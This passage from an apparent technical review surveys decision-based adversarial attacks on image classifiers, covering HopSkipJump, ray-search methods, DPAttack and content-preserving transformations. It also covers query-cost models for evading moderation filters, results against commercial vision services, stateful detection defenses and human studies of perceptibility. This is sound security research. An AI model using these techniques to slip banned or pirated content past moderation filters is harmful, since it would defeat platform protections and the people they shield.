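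The attacker then takes a step along the estimated normal, away from the correct region, and bisects back towards the original. In round t, the attacker first tries a step equal to the current distance to the original divided by the square root of t, and halves it if the model classifies the new point correctly. The distance here is 1 in the first round, so the first step tried has length 1.

| Move | Point reached | Distance from the original |
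|---|---|---|
| start | (2, 0) | 2 |
| first bisection | (1, 0) | 1 |
| step of length 1 along the normal | (1.707, 0.707) | 1.848 |
| second bisection | (0.707, 0.293) | 0.765 |
| step of length 0.541 along the normal | (1.090, 0.676) | 1.282 |
| third bisection | (0.617, 0.383) | 0.726 |
| optimum | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 |

Each step along the normal temporarily increases the distance to the original, but it also changes the direction of the line back to the original, so the next bisection meets the boundary at a closer point. Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a sufficiently smooth boundary, this process converges to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. On a curved boundary, that point may be only a local optimum, with a closer point elsewhere.

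The estimate is far less accurate for real images than in the plane. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, derive a formula for estimates of this form. If the attacker tests q perpendicular directions in a space of n dimensions, the angle α between the estimate and the true direction satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\alpha] = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\right)$$

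With 100 queries on an image of 150,528 values, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is typically about 0.021, so the estimate is nearly 89 degrees off. With 10,000 queries it is still about 78 degrees off. Even the 100-query estimate is useful, because its cosine is about eight times that of a single random direction, which is typically only about 0.0026.

Chen and colleagues also correct for bisection never ending exactly on the boundary. If the current point is slightly too far inside the misclassified region, nearly all replies are +1, and the plain average is mostly noise from the random directions. They therefore subtract the mean reply from each reply before averaging, so that the estimate is zero instead of noise when all replies are the same.

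The attack uses 100√t queries for the estimate in round t. For a 224 by 224 image, each bisection takes about 26 queries at the precision Chen and colleagues recommend, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds. The next table gives the median l2 distances they report for 100 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50. For comparison, changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 12.2.

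| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| OPT | targeted | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump | targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

The targeted attacks made much slower progress. After 1,000 queries, even HopSkipJump had produced images that were still a long way from the originals.

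### Searching along rays

OPT, the attack by Cheng, Le and colleagues, belongs to a family that describes the same problem differently. Instead of moving a point along the boundary, the attacker turns a ray that starts at the original x and measures how far away the boundary is along it. For a direction d, that distance is

$$g(d) = \min\{r > 0 : f(x + r\,d) \neq y\}$$

where f is the model's label and y the correct one. Bisection gives g(d) for any ray that reaches the misclassified region. Since g is a number that usually changes gradually as the ray turns, the attacker has recovered something like a score from bare labels and can look for directions in which it falls.

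OPT estimates the slope of g by turning the ray slightly and measuring the distance again, but each measurement requires a new bisection. *Sign-OPT* checks only whether the new ray is better, which takes one query at the old distance. In the plane, the ray towards (1, 0) meets the boundary at distance 1. If the attacker turns it upwards by 0.1 radians, the point at distance 1 is (0.995, 0.100), which the model still misclassifies, so the boundary is closer along the new ray. Turning it downwards gives (0.995, −0.100), which the model classifies correctly, so that ray is worse. Like HopSkipJump, *Sign-OPT* then adds up many random directions, each with a plus or minus sign.

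RayS, from 2020, considers only directions in which every value moves up or down by the same amount, instead of estimating a slope. It is designed for untargeted attacks with the l-infinity norm. These directions point to the corners of the permitted region, where strong gradient attacks often end up, and for a linear model a corner is always the best choice. The plane has only four such directions, and (1, 1) is the best here because it reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0.5), where neither coordinate has changed by more than 0.5.

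An image has too many sign patterns to try them all, so RayS works from coarse to fine. It starts by raising every value. It then divides the list of values into two blocks, flips the sign of one block at a time, and keeps a flip if it shortens the distance to the boundary. It repeats this with 4 blocks, 8 blocks and so on. Neighbouring pixels often need to move in the same direction, so flipping large blocks makes quick progress at first.

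Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, found that RayS spent about ten queries on bisection to measure each direction. They compare two candidate directions at the same radius instead. If one gives a wrong label and the other doesn't, the first is better, and the exact distances don't matter. If a is the chance that a candidate's boundary lies within the test radius, one comparison separates two independent candidates with probability

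$$2a(1-a)$$

This reaches its maximum of one half when a is one half. The attacker then needs two comparisons on average, or four queries. In practice, the version of the attack that chooses the radius this way used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per pair on six networks. On ResNet-50, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 99.3% of images with an average of 686 queries, while RayS succeeded on 98.8% with an average of 1,244.

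### The best attacks of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on finding a better starting direction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, observe that most earlier attacks start from random noise, a random image or the all-ones pattern of RayS. Their attack, DPAttack, instead splits the original image into small blocks, measures how strongly coarse and fine patterns vary between them, and draws noise with the same mixture of patterns. The signs of the noise values form the starting direction, which takes no queries to compute.

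On ResNet-50, the average l-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.078 along this direction, compared with 0.518 along RayS's starting direction. Many images therefore need only a small further reduction to get below a limit of 0.05. DPAttack then flips whole runs of identical signs, which preserves the pattern and leaves roughly 6,000 to 20,000 units to search instead of 150,000.

For targeted attacks, the main difficulty is finding any ray that reaches the chosen class. *GuidedRay* builds a direction from a picture of the target class by recording only whether each pixel value is higher or lower than in the original. On ImageNet, 10.1% of these directions reached the target class at some distance, compared with 0.5% of directions based on pictures of other classes. The attack therefore creates many variants of the target picture by rotating it, cropping it, adding noise or changing its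 colours. It tests each variant's direction with one query until one works, then refines that direction with the RayS search.

Xu and colleagues improve the search with momentum, so that each update also accounts for the direction of earlier ones. Another version, PARS-OPT, also uses gradients from substitute models. Against CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, *Sign-OPT* succeeded on 19.4% of images within 10,000 queries. Momentum alone raised this to 30.7%, and adding two substitute models raised it to 78.8%.

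| Attack | Goal | Model | Limit on the change | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack | untargeted | ResNet-50 | l-infinity 0.05 | 50 | 55.0% |
| DPAttack | untargeted | ResNet-50 | l-infinity 0.05 | 1,000 | 97.5% |
| DPAttack | untargeted | CLIP (ViT-H-14) | l-infinity 0.05 | 1,000 | 78.5% |
| PARS-OPT with two substitutes | untargeted | CLIP (ViT-L/14) | mean square error 0.001 | 10,000 | 78.8% |
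| *GuidedRay*, one target picture | targeted | DenseNet-121 | l-infinity 0.2 | 5,000 | 40.2% |
| *GuidedRay*, 30 target pictures | targeted | DenseNet-121 | l-infinity 0.2 | 5,000 | 77.4% |
| *GuidedRay*, one target picture | targeted | CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 | l-infinity 0.03 | 5,000 | 81.0% |
| *GuidedRay*, one target picture | targeted | the same design, adversarially trained | l-infinity 0.03 | 5,000 | 5.7% |

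Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, still makes these attacks much less successful. DPAttack succeeded on about half of the images against an adversarially trained ImageNet network within 1,000 queries, and on just over a fifth against a CIFAR-10 network. It succeeded much more often against commercial services. With an l-infinity limit of 0.05, it changed Google Cloud Vision's answer for every picture tested, with a median of 21 queries. It succeeded on 75% of pictures against Tencent's service and 90% against Baidu's.

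The 1.2 million queries reported in 2017 and the 21 reported for DPAttack aren't directly comparable, because the attacks stopped at different points. The 2017 attack kept shrinking the change until it could make no further progress, while DPAttack stops as soon as no value has changed by more than about 13 brightness levels. Papers also define success differently. For example, Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, report how quickly an attack reduces the l2 distance by a given percentage.

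The TEA attack starts from a picture of the target class and blends its smooth areas towards the original image. It preserves the picture's edges because they help to keep the target label. TEA needed 251 queries on average to cut the distance to the original by 60%, compared with 845 for the next best attack. But after 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, the median distance was still 41.1, or about 27 brightness levels per pixel value. A different attack then took over the refinement, and the median distance was 4.0 at 20,000 queries.

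Comparisons with older attacks also need some caution. Chen and colleagues report that targeted HopSkipJump reached a median l2 distance of 10.95 on ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries, while Swaminathan and Akgün report 79.6 for the same attack, network design and number of queries. Results for untargeted attacks with the l-infinity norm also conflict. Chen and colleagues report that half of the images were within 0.017 of the originals after 5,000 queries, but when Wang and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries and a change of 0.05, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 12.7% of images. Different trained weights and attack settings may explain part of these gaps. A new attack's lead over HopSkipJump may therefore be partly due to how the researchers testing it ran HopSkipJump.

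### The norm inside the objective

For all their differences, these attacks either minimise a norm or try to get below a limit on one. Chen and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x', x) \quad \text{such that} \quad \phi(x') = 1$$

where d is a distance such as the l2 or l-infinity norm. This is almost the same problem as the one the standard rules pose, because if $r^*$ is the smallest distance at which the model errs, an attacker with budget ε can succeed when ε is larger than $r^*$. In the plane, $r^*$ is 0.707, so a budget of 0.75 is enough and a budget of 0.7 is not. An attack that stopped at 0.765 would miss the error within a budget of 0.75, which is why too few queries can make a model look more robust than it is.

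Chen and colleagues use this connection to calculate robust accuracy from attack success rates. If a model labels 80% of ordinary images correctly and the attack succeeds within the budget on 70% of those, its robust accuracy is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%.

The Boundary Attack was built for the same game. Brendel and colleagues describe an adversary who sees only the model's final decisions and wants to change its decision about a particular input "by inducing a minimal perturbation to the sample". Their examples of deployed systems are reasons to study attackers who see only decisions, but not reasons to think such an attacker would need the smallest possible change.

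Later papers combine the same two assumptions. Xu and colleagues point to cloud vision services and biometric recognisers that reveal only a label, and then minimise the l2 norm of the change. Liu and colleagues also cite commercial services, but give their attacker an "imperceptible budget". Wang and colleagues do give a reason for the limit, which is that an attack that exceeds it is easily detected or counts as unsuccessful. Easy detection matters only if someone is looking for signs of tampering, and counting the attack as unsuccessful is only a scoring convention.

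*GuidedRay* includes the limit in its definition of an adversarial example, so a misclassified image that exceeds the limit doesn't count, whatever it shows. But its limit for ImageNet is 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, and it's hard to argue that people wouldn't notice a change that large.

The norm also shapes the search. The Boundary Attack works with any yes-or-no test of whether the model has erred, but it moves on a sphere around the original and then steps inwards. HopSkipJump bisects along a straight line to the original, and the ray methods measure distance from the original. Replacing the norm with another distortion measure would therefore require changing how these attacks move as well as how researchers score them. An attacker who could use any misclassified point could have stopped at (2, 0), before the first bisection.

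## Decision-based attacks that need only preserve the content

Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can use any change that gets the stream past a copyright filter, as long as the audience can still follow the fight. The attacker doesn't need to minimize the distance between the altered stream and the original, so the search can stop at the first success.

### Searching over a few parameters

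Let $T(x;\theta)$ be the image that results from applying a transformation with parameters $\theta$ to the original $x$. The parameters might be an angle of rotation, the position of a crop or the colour of an overlay. The attacker wants any $\theta$ for which

$$f(T(x;\theta)) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad T(x;\theta) \in P_K(x)$$

where $f$ is the model's label, $y$ the correct one, and $P_K(x)$ the set of images in which enough observers still find the content of $x$. Checking the first condition takes one query and needs only the model's decision. The attacker can usually check the second by looking at the picture, which takes no query at all.

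This search is far smaller than a search over pixels. A rotation combined with a shift has only the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift as parameters. With 31 angles and five values for each shift, there are 775 combinations, and an attacker could try them all. Ten levels for just 20 pixel values would give 10²⁰ combinations. A visible transformation also moves the image a long way in pixel space, so the attacker doesn't have to find the decision boundary and then stay close to it.

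To find images that mislead Jev, Zeng and colleagues vary a handful of parameters for each kind of change, such as the strength of a perspective distortion or the size of a marking. Each parameter has a few fixed levels. The program makes every candidate directly from the original image, because edits made on top of earlier edits could gradually destroy the content.

Most decision-based attacks still work on pixels. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) criticizes existing methods for this and searches instead in a compressed representation of what the image shows. It still aims for results that look faithful to the original, which the boxing audience would not require.

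### Random lines on handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues tried a very simple search of this kind on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained. The network was then the best defence under the standard rules, and other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it within its l-infinity limit of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues drew a randomly oriented line across the digit, submitted the image, and tried another line if the network still gave the right answer. They needed a median of 6 queries to find an error. The attack used no knowledge of the network's weights, architecture or training data.

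Suppose each new line has the same chance $p$ of causing an error, whatever the digit. The chance of at least one error within $n$ queries is then

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is 11%, the chance of at least one success is 44% after five queries and just over 50% after six, so the median is six queries. Any constant $p$ between about 10.9% and 12.9% gives the same median.

The real chance probably varies from digit to digit. A neatly written 0 may be far from the decision boundary in most directions, while a sloppy 4 may already be close to the boundary with 9. The median alone doesn't show these differences. If a line had a 30% chance of working on half of the digits and a 3% chance on the other half, the median would still be 6, but the attacker would do much worse in a long search than if the chance were the same for every digit.

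| Queries allowed | Success if the chance is 11% for every digit | Success if it is 30% for half of them and 3% for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 16.5% |
| 6 | 50% | 52% |
| 10 | 69% | 62% |
| 20 | 90% | 73% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 89% |

In the mixed case, the first few lines succeed on most of the easy digits. About 88% of the digits that remain after six lines are hard, and the next line has only about a 6% chance of working. An attacker who has failed several times should therefore expect to need more attempts than the median.

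The lines may also make the attack look slightly more successful than it is. They are meant to preserve the content, but a badly placed line could make a 1 look like a 7, and the network's changed answer would then be correct.

### Rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) had already studied a similar search with rotations and shifts. Attackers could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its width or height. One attacker tried a single random combination, another tried ten, and a third tried all 775 combinations in a grid. A fourth had full access to the model and followed its gradients for 200 steps. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks against each attacker.

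| Attacker | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.0% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| one random combination | 63.4% | 60.9% | 94.2% |
| 200 gradient steps | 63.1% | 62.7% | 79.8% |
| ten random combinations | 47.8% | 20.1% | 73.3% |
| the whole grid | 31.4% | 2.8% | 26.0% |

On ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did no better than a single random guess. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many small peaks and, on MNIST, large flat areas. An attacker who follows the gradient climbs the nearest peak, which often isn't high enough to cause an error. Random guesses cover the whole range and need only the model's decisions. An attacker with full access could also guess at random, but the extra access helps little in this search.

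The ImageNet figures also show how much the chances vary between images. One random combination reduced accuracy from 76.0% to 63.4%, so it fooled the network on about one in six of the images that it had classified correctly. If every image had the same one-in-six chance, ten combinations would have left an accuracy of about 12%:

$$76.0\% \times \left(\frac{63.4}{76.0}\right)^{10} \approx 12\%$$

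The actual figure was 47.8%. Engstrom and colleagues also counted how many grid points fooled the network on each image. For most images only a few did, but for a substantial minority at least a fifth of the grid did.

Rotating or shifting a picture can push part of it out of the frame, so missing content might cause some of the errors. To rule this out, Engstrom and colleagues added black borders wide enough to keep the whole picture visible and trained a network on the bordered images. Ten random combinations of rotation and shift still cut the network's ImageNet accuracy from 73.6% to 29.5%.

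Training on random rotations and shifts raised ImageNet accuracy against the whole grid only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Training on the worst of ten random combinations for each image raised it to 52.8%. Also taking a majority vote over several randomly transformed copies of each input raised it to 56%.

### Newer models and deployed filters

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tests 36 image classifiers on six groups of image changes, with no limit on the size of the change. The groups include random perturbations, coloured geometric masks over the image, added objects and common image corruptions. Another group, artistic renditions, consists of new pictures of the same classes, so it fits the content-constrained setting better than the content-preserving one. None of the attacks adapt to the model's outputs.

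Averaged over the six groups, the attacks changed a right answer to a wrong one on 10.3% of images for DINOv2-G, the most robust model, compared with an average of 34.3% for models trained conventionally on labelled images. Models trained on more data did modestly better. A tenfold increase in training images went with a fall of about 3.2 percentage points in the attacks' success rate, so the trend predicts a difference of only about 13 points between the smallest dataset (1.2 million images) and the largest (22 billion). Part of that difference may be due to model size, since larger datasets tended to go with larger models.

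Six people took a test with one of the geometric masks, choosing between ten classes with no time limit. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% even when the mask was most opaque. Zimmerli and colleagues compared them with models, several of which did much worse even with the faintest mask.

Website operators may want to use this gap in CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to let people into a website and keep programs out. Here the defender wants an image that people can read and a model can't. In *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) argue that faint noise is poorly suited to this because it has to be designed for a particular model, and the operator doesn't know which model a visitor's program will use. In their tests, visible masks that left the puzzles solvable for people lowered every model's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

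An attacker can also reuse a change that works on many images instead of searching again for each new one. Zeng and colleagues used a set of training images to choose one configuration for each kind of change, then applied these configurations to held-out images without further queries. The fixed configurations reversed an average of 33.15% of Jev's correct decisions.

Deployed filters are vulnerable too. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial image-moderation services and found that fixed, untuned transformations changed between about 1% and 44% of unsafe verdicts to safe.

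### The price of a failed attempt

Extra queries help an attacker who wants a small change, because they make the change smaller. Someone pirating a boxing match gains nothing from a smaller change, since he only needs to preserve the content. Extra attempts are a drawback for him, because each failure exposes that content to the filter meant to stop it.

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) argues that researchers had been measuring the efficiency of decision-based attacks in the wrong way, because most papers count all queries equally. Equal counting makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee per query, as with a paid image classification service. On a social media site, however, an accepted holiday photo has almost no consequences for the user, while a blocked image may lead to a suspended account.

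They call a query flagged if the target system classifies it as the bad content it is meant to stop. This depends only on the system's decision. A picture of a puppy that the filter wrongly blocks is a flagged query, and a banned image that gets through is not. If $Q_{total}$ is the number of all queries and $Q_{flagged}$ the number of flagged ones, the attacker's cost is

$$\text{cost} = Q_{total}\cdot c_0 + Q_{flagged}\cdot c_{flagged}$$

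Here $c_0$ is the base cost of any query and $c_{flagged}$ the additional penalty for a flagged one.

Debenedetti and colleagues ran existing attacks against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, treating the original image's class as the forbidden one. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reduce the median change to an l2 distance of 10 or an l-infinity distance of 8/255.

| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
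|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | l2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | l2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | l2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | l2 | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | l-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | l-infinity | 328 | 244 | 74% |

Attacks that use their queries efficiently work at the decision boundary, where each reply is most informative because the filter is about equally likely to flag the query or pass it. About half of their queries should therefore be flagged.

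Suppose each query costs a tenth of a cent and each flagged query incurs an additional penalty of 1 dollar. OPT then costs 9.73 dollars for its queries and 4,975 dollars in penalties, or about 4,985 dollars. The Boundary Attack costs 4.56 dollars plus 3,843 dollars, or about 3,848 dollars. The Boundary Attack makes less than half as many queries as OPT, but it is only 23% cheaper because a larger share of its queries are flagged.

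The penalties are hard to estimate, since platforms say little about their filters. Debenedetti and colleagues looked at the rules two platforms had published by October 2023. Meta restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, with stronger measures after that. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day but suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which they guess means five to ten. They conclude that a flagged query probably harms an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. Even RayS, the attack in the table with the fewest flagged queries, would far exceed ten violations.

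In a simple content-preserving search, by contrast, every attempt before the first success is flagged, and the search ends at the first unflagged query. With the random lines, a median search of six queries would be flagged five times. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, the expected number of flags is $(1-p)/p$, or about eight when $p$ is 11%.

Digits are an easy target, so the ImageNet results make a fairer comparison. With ten random rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues fooled a ResNet-50 on about 37% of the images it had classified correctly. Against a filter, that search would raise at most ten flags, whereas RayS needed 244 to bring half of its images within the distance limit. Rotations and shifts raise far fewer flags, but they fail on many images however long the attacker continues. Even the whole grid of 775 combinations worked on only about 59%. The attacker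 could then try another kind of change, at the risk of more flags.

An attacker who only has to preserve the content can also make large, visible changes, which lose almost nothing when saved as an ordinary 8-bit image. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that real services expect such images, while norm-minimising attacks typically take steps far smaller than one brightness level. They had to use coarser steps when they ran RayS against a commercial detector of sexual images, and the detector was much harder to evade than their other models. RayS made 172 flagged queries to reach a median change of 32/255, which was already noticeable.

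### Unflagged queries are not free

An attacker who wants a small change can make fewer flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to do this. The trade was favourable for RayS, which needed less than half as many flagged queries but about two to three and a half times as many queries in total. For the attacks that minimise the l2 norm, the number of flagged queries fell by a factor of about 1.5 to 7, but the total number of queries rose by a factor of 350 to 1,420.

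For HopSkipJump, the redesign cut the flags from 953 to about 611 but raised the number of unflagged queries from 799 to more than 1.1 million. The attacker therefore saves money only if a flag costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query. That ratio is in the middle of the range that Debenedetti and colleagues consider realistic. They accept that their l2 attacks are probably impractical in many cases.

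Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that the redesigned attacks work as if unflagged queries were unlimited. They imagine an attacker on X (formerly Twitter) who has to open a new account after ten violations or after reaching the daily limit of 2,400 posts. A redesigned attack may make about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up ten accounts, while the unflagged ones would use up about 400.

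The example assumes the attacker is in a hurry. A daily limit resets overnight, whereas a record of violations may not, so a patient attacker could send the million posts from a single account in about 417 days. That is far too slow for someone streaming a live boxing match. Unflagged queries therefore require either many accounts or a lot of time, and which matters more depends on how long the content stays valuable.

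Salmani and colleagues write the total cost as

$$\text{total cost} = N_{flagged}\cdot c^{*} + N_{unflagged}$$

with an unflagged query as the unit of price. This is the earlier formula divided by $c_0$, with $c^{*} = 1 + c_{flagged}/c_0$. Older attacks in effect assume that $c^{*}$ is 1, and the redesigned ones that it is infinite. Salmani and colleagues instead let the attack adjust its mix of queries to whatever the ratio is, and report improvements of up to 40% in some cases.

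Their objection matters much less for the simple content-preserving search, which makes only one unflagged query. Because this search can't trade flagged queries for unflagged ones, its difficulty depends almost entirely on how many flagged queries the defender will tolerate.

### What the defender can do with the queries

A platform that logs flagged uploads can close an account after a set number of them. If each attempt has an 11% chance of success, an attacker has an 11% chance per account when the platform closes accounts after the first flag, and a 69% chance when it allows ten flags. In the mixed case from the earlier table, the chances are 16.5% and 62%. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that researchers who propose defences should report how many flagged queries an attacker needs before succeeding. A platform could use this number to decide how strict its limit has to be.

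A very strict limit punishes innocent users. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless photos and its errors are independent. Someone who posts 100 harmless photos has a 63% chance of at least one flag, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of ten. This may be one reason platforms give several warnings. A site could also send an account's uploads to a human reviewer after the first flag, which would make further attempts harder without banning anyone by mistake.

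Limits on the total number of posts mainly affect long attacks. At 2,400 posts a day, the original Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would take 500 days. The 1,752 queries listed for HopSkipJump in the table would fit into one day, as would any of the short searches described above.

Defenders can also run a detector that searches the log for the long series of similar images typical of decision-based attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reviews several such detectors. An early one compared queries only within each account, so an attacker with several accounts could evade it. Blacklight, a later system, stores short fingerprints of all queries in one database and looks for matches regardless of account. Another detector looks for accounts whose queries often fall close to the decision boundary, where the model's two highest scores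 are almost equal.

Similar images aren't always a sign of an attack. A surveillance camera, for instance, sends thousands of nearly identical frames. The new detector in the 2026 paper therefore adds a second test. After grouping similar queries, it examines how the model's scores change over time. The defender can see these scores even if the attacker can't. In an attack, each query depends on the replies to earlier ones, so the scores are related in a way that, according to the paper, wouldn't be expected in ordinary footage.

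The detector found every attack in some tests, with a false alarm rate of at most 6%. Other leading detectors found up to 97% of attacks but had false alarm rates of up to 42%. The attacks included the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and an attack that adapts its queries to avoid detection and had defeated earlier systems.

A false alarm rate of 6% is still high for a large platform. If one in 1,000 query sequences comes from an attacker, the detector will raise about 61 alarms per 1,000 sequences, about 60 of them false. At a rate of 42%, it would raise about 420 false alarms. Such an alarm could justify a closer look or a slower connection, but it would hardly justify an automatic ban.

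The paper assumes an attacker who wants to stay within a small distance of the original, and the attacks it tests typically take hundreds or thousands of queries. A content-preserving search may end after six queries, which leaves very few scores in which to find a pattern. Its images may also differ from each other much more than the detector is designed for. The second test looks for dependence on earlier replies, which random attempts don't have. Such detectors are therefore best suited to catching long searches for small changes, while counting flags works better against short searches with visible changes.

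Neither method helps when the first attempt succeeds, because no flag or series of queries comes before it. Alecci and colleagues recommend that platforms use a moderation service as one layer among several, test it regularly with realistic transformations, and pass uncertain or high-risk cases to further automated checks or human reviewers.

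## Measuring whether a change can be noticed

An attacker who has to make an indistinguishable change succeeds only if a person with the original at hand can't tell the two images apart. A distortion measure $d$ suits this setting if it predicts how that comparison will turn out. For each original $x$ there should be a threshold $r(x)$ such that

$$d(x, x') < r(x) \iff \text{the observer cannot tell } x' \text{ from } x$$

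The threshold may differ between pictures, since faint grain that disappears in a photograph of gravel would stand out in a clear sky. For any one picture, though, the same threshold must work for every kind of change. If a blurred copy and a noisy copy are both only just noticeable, they must be equally far from the original. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) used this consequence to test pixel norms without knowing the threshold.

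### Asking people directly

In an ABX test, a participant sees the original A, the changed image B and a third image X, which is a copy of A or B with equal probability. The participant has to choose which one it is. Someone who sees no difference will be right half the time. If $D = 1$ stands for the answer "X is the changed image", the chance of a right answer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[D(x')=1] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1-\Pr[D(x)=1]\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\zeta_D(x,x')$$

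for anyone who does at least as well as chance. Here $\zeta_D$ is the same gap that defined going unnoticed, so an accuracy of 75% means a gap of 50 percentage points. A tolerance of 1% allows an accuracy of at most 50.5%. Telling 50.5% from pure guessing takes about 40,000 answers, whereas 400 are enough to tell 55% from guessing. It is therefore much easier to show that people can see a change than to show that they can't.

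An average over many people can also be misleading. If one person in ten always spots the change and the rest guess between two options, the group scores 55%. That is close to chance, but the change would still be noticed if the person guarding the system were one of those who always spot it.

Asking participants whether two images are the same or different is simpler than a forced choice, but the answers depend on how cautious people are about saying "different". One participant might say it for 30% of changed pairs and 4% of identical pairs, and another for 60% and 34%. The second seems to notice twice as many changes, but the gap between the two rates is 26 points for both participants. A same-or-different test therefore needs some identical pairs as a control. A forced choice avoids most of this problem because participants have to pick one of the images however cautious they are.

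Viewing time matters because people have to search. Suppose the change is confined to one of 100 patches and an observer checks 20 patches per second. After one second the observer has found the change in 20% of trials and guesses correctly in half of the rest, for an accuracy of 60%. After five seconds the accuracy is 100%. A bored participant who stops looking after one second stays at 60%, however long the images remain on the screen. Gilmer and colleagues write that indistinguishability depends on how long observers have and whether they are motivated to find differences. A result from a one-second test therefore doesn't carry over to an official who has hours to examine a suspicious ballot.

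### Where lp norms go wrong

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, distinguish two ways a distance limit can fail. It can exclude images that look like the original and allow images that look different, in which case it is neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity, respectively.

A picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shows the first failure. Shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the l2 distance is 388 and the l-infinity distance is 1, both the largest possible. But the pattern is the same except at the edges, and few people would notice the shift. In both norms, a plain grey square is half as far from either striped picture as they are from each other, though up close it looks nothing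 like them.

Ordinary photographs show a similar but smaller effect. Sharif and colleagues measured two small pictures that Engstrom and colleagues had slightly rotated and shifted. Both still looked much like their originals, but each was at an l2 distance of at least 15.83 from its original. By comparison, an l-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an l2 distance of at most about 1.74 for pictures of that size.

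Image engineers have known about the second failure for much longer. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) distorted a photograph of Einstein in several ways and adjusted six of the versions to have almost the same mean square error, between 306 and 313 for pixel values from 0 to 255. This is a root-mean-square change of about 17.6 brightness levels per pixel. One version was slightly brighter but otherwise looked fine, while others were badly blurred, noisy or full of compression blocks.

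Wang and Bovik trace this to four assumptions behind every lp norm:

- the arrangement of the pixels doesn't matter;
- the relation between the change and the picture doesn't matter;
- it doesn't matter whether a pixel becomes lighter or darker;
- all pixels are equally important.

None of these holds for human vision. For example, adding 20 levels to every pixel brightens the picture, whereas adding or subtracting 20 at random covers it in noise. Every lp norm gives the two changes the same size.

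A different object can even be closer under a norm than a noisy copy of the same object. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for close pairs of handwritten digits from different classes. He found a 7 and a 9 that differ in 91 pixels (the l0 distance), with an l1 distance of 19.9 and an l2 distance of 3.21. Changing every pixel of the 7 by 0.3 would give an l0 distance of 784, an l1 distance of about 235 and an l2 distance of 8.4. Under these three norms, the 9 is closer to the 7 than the noisy copy is. Under the l-infinity norm, the noisy copy is closer, at a distance of 0.3 compared with 0.996 for the 9. Goodfellow notes that l0 and l1 can do better in other examples.

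Sharif and colleagues tested the second failure on people. They recruited 399 participants in the United States for three online studies, one for each of the l0, l2 and l-infinity norms. One group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw pictures altered to mislead only a neural network, and a third saw pictures altered to mislead people as well. All the changes stayed within limits that earlier papers had used. Each participant labelled 25 pictures by choosing from ten classes.

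In the l0 study, changing about 4% of the pixels in a handwritten digit, or roughly 31 of 784, reduced people's accuracy to 3%. Random guessing would have given 10%, so the changed pictures must often have looked like some other digit. Sharif and colleagues reached the same general conclusion for the other two norms. They stress that this doesn't mean the changes in published adversarial examples are visible, because an attack may produce a faint change even when the limit allows an obvious one.

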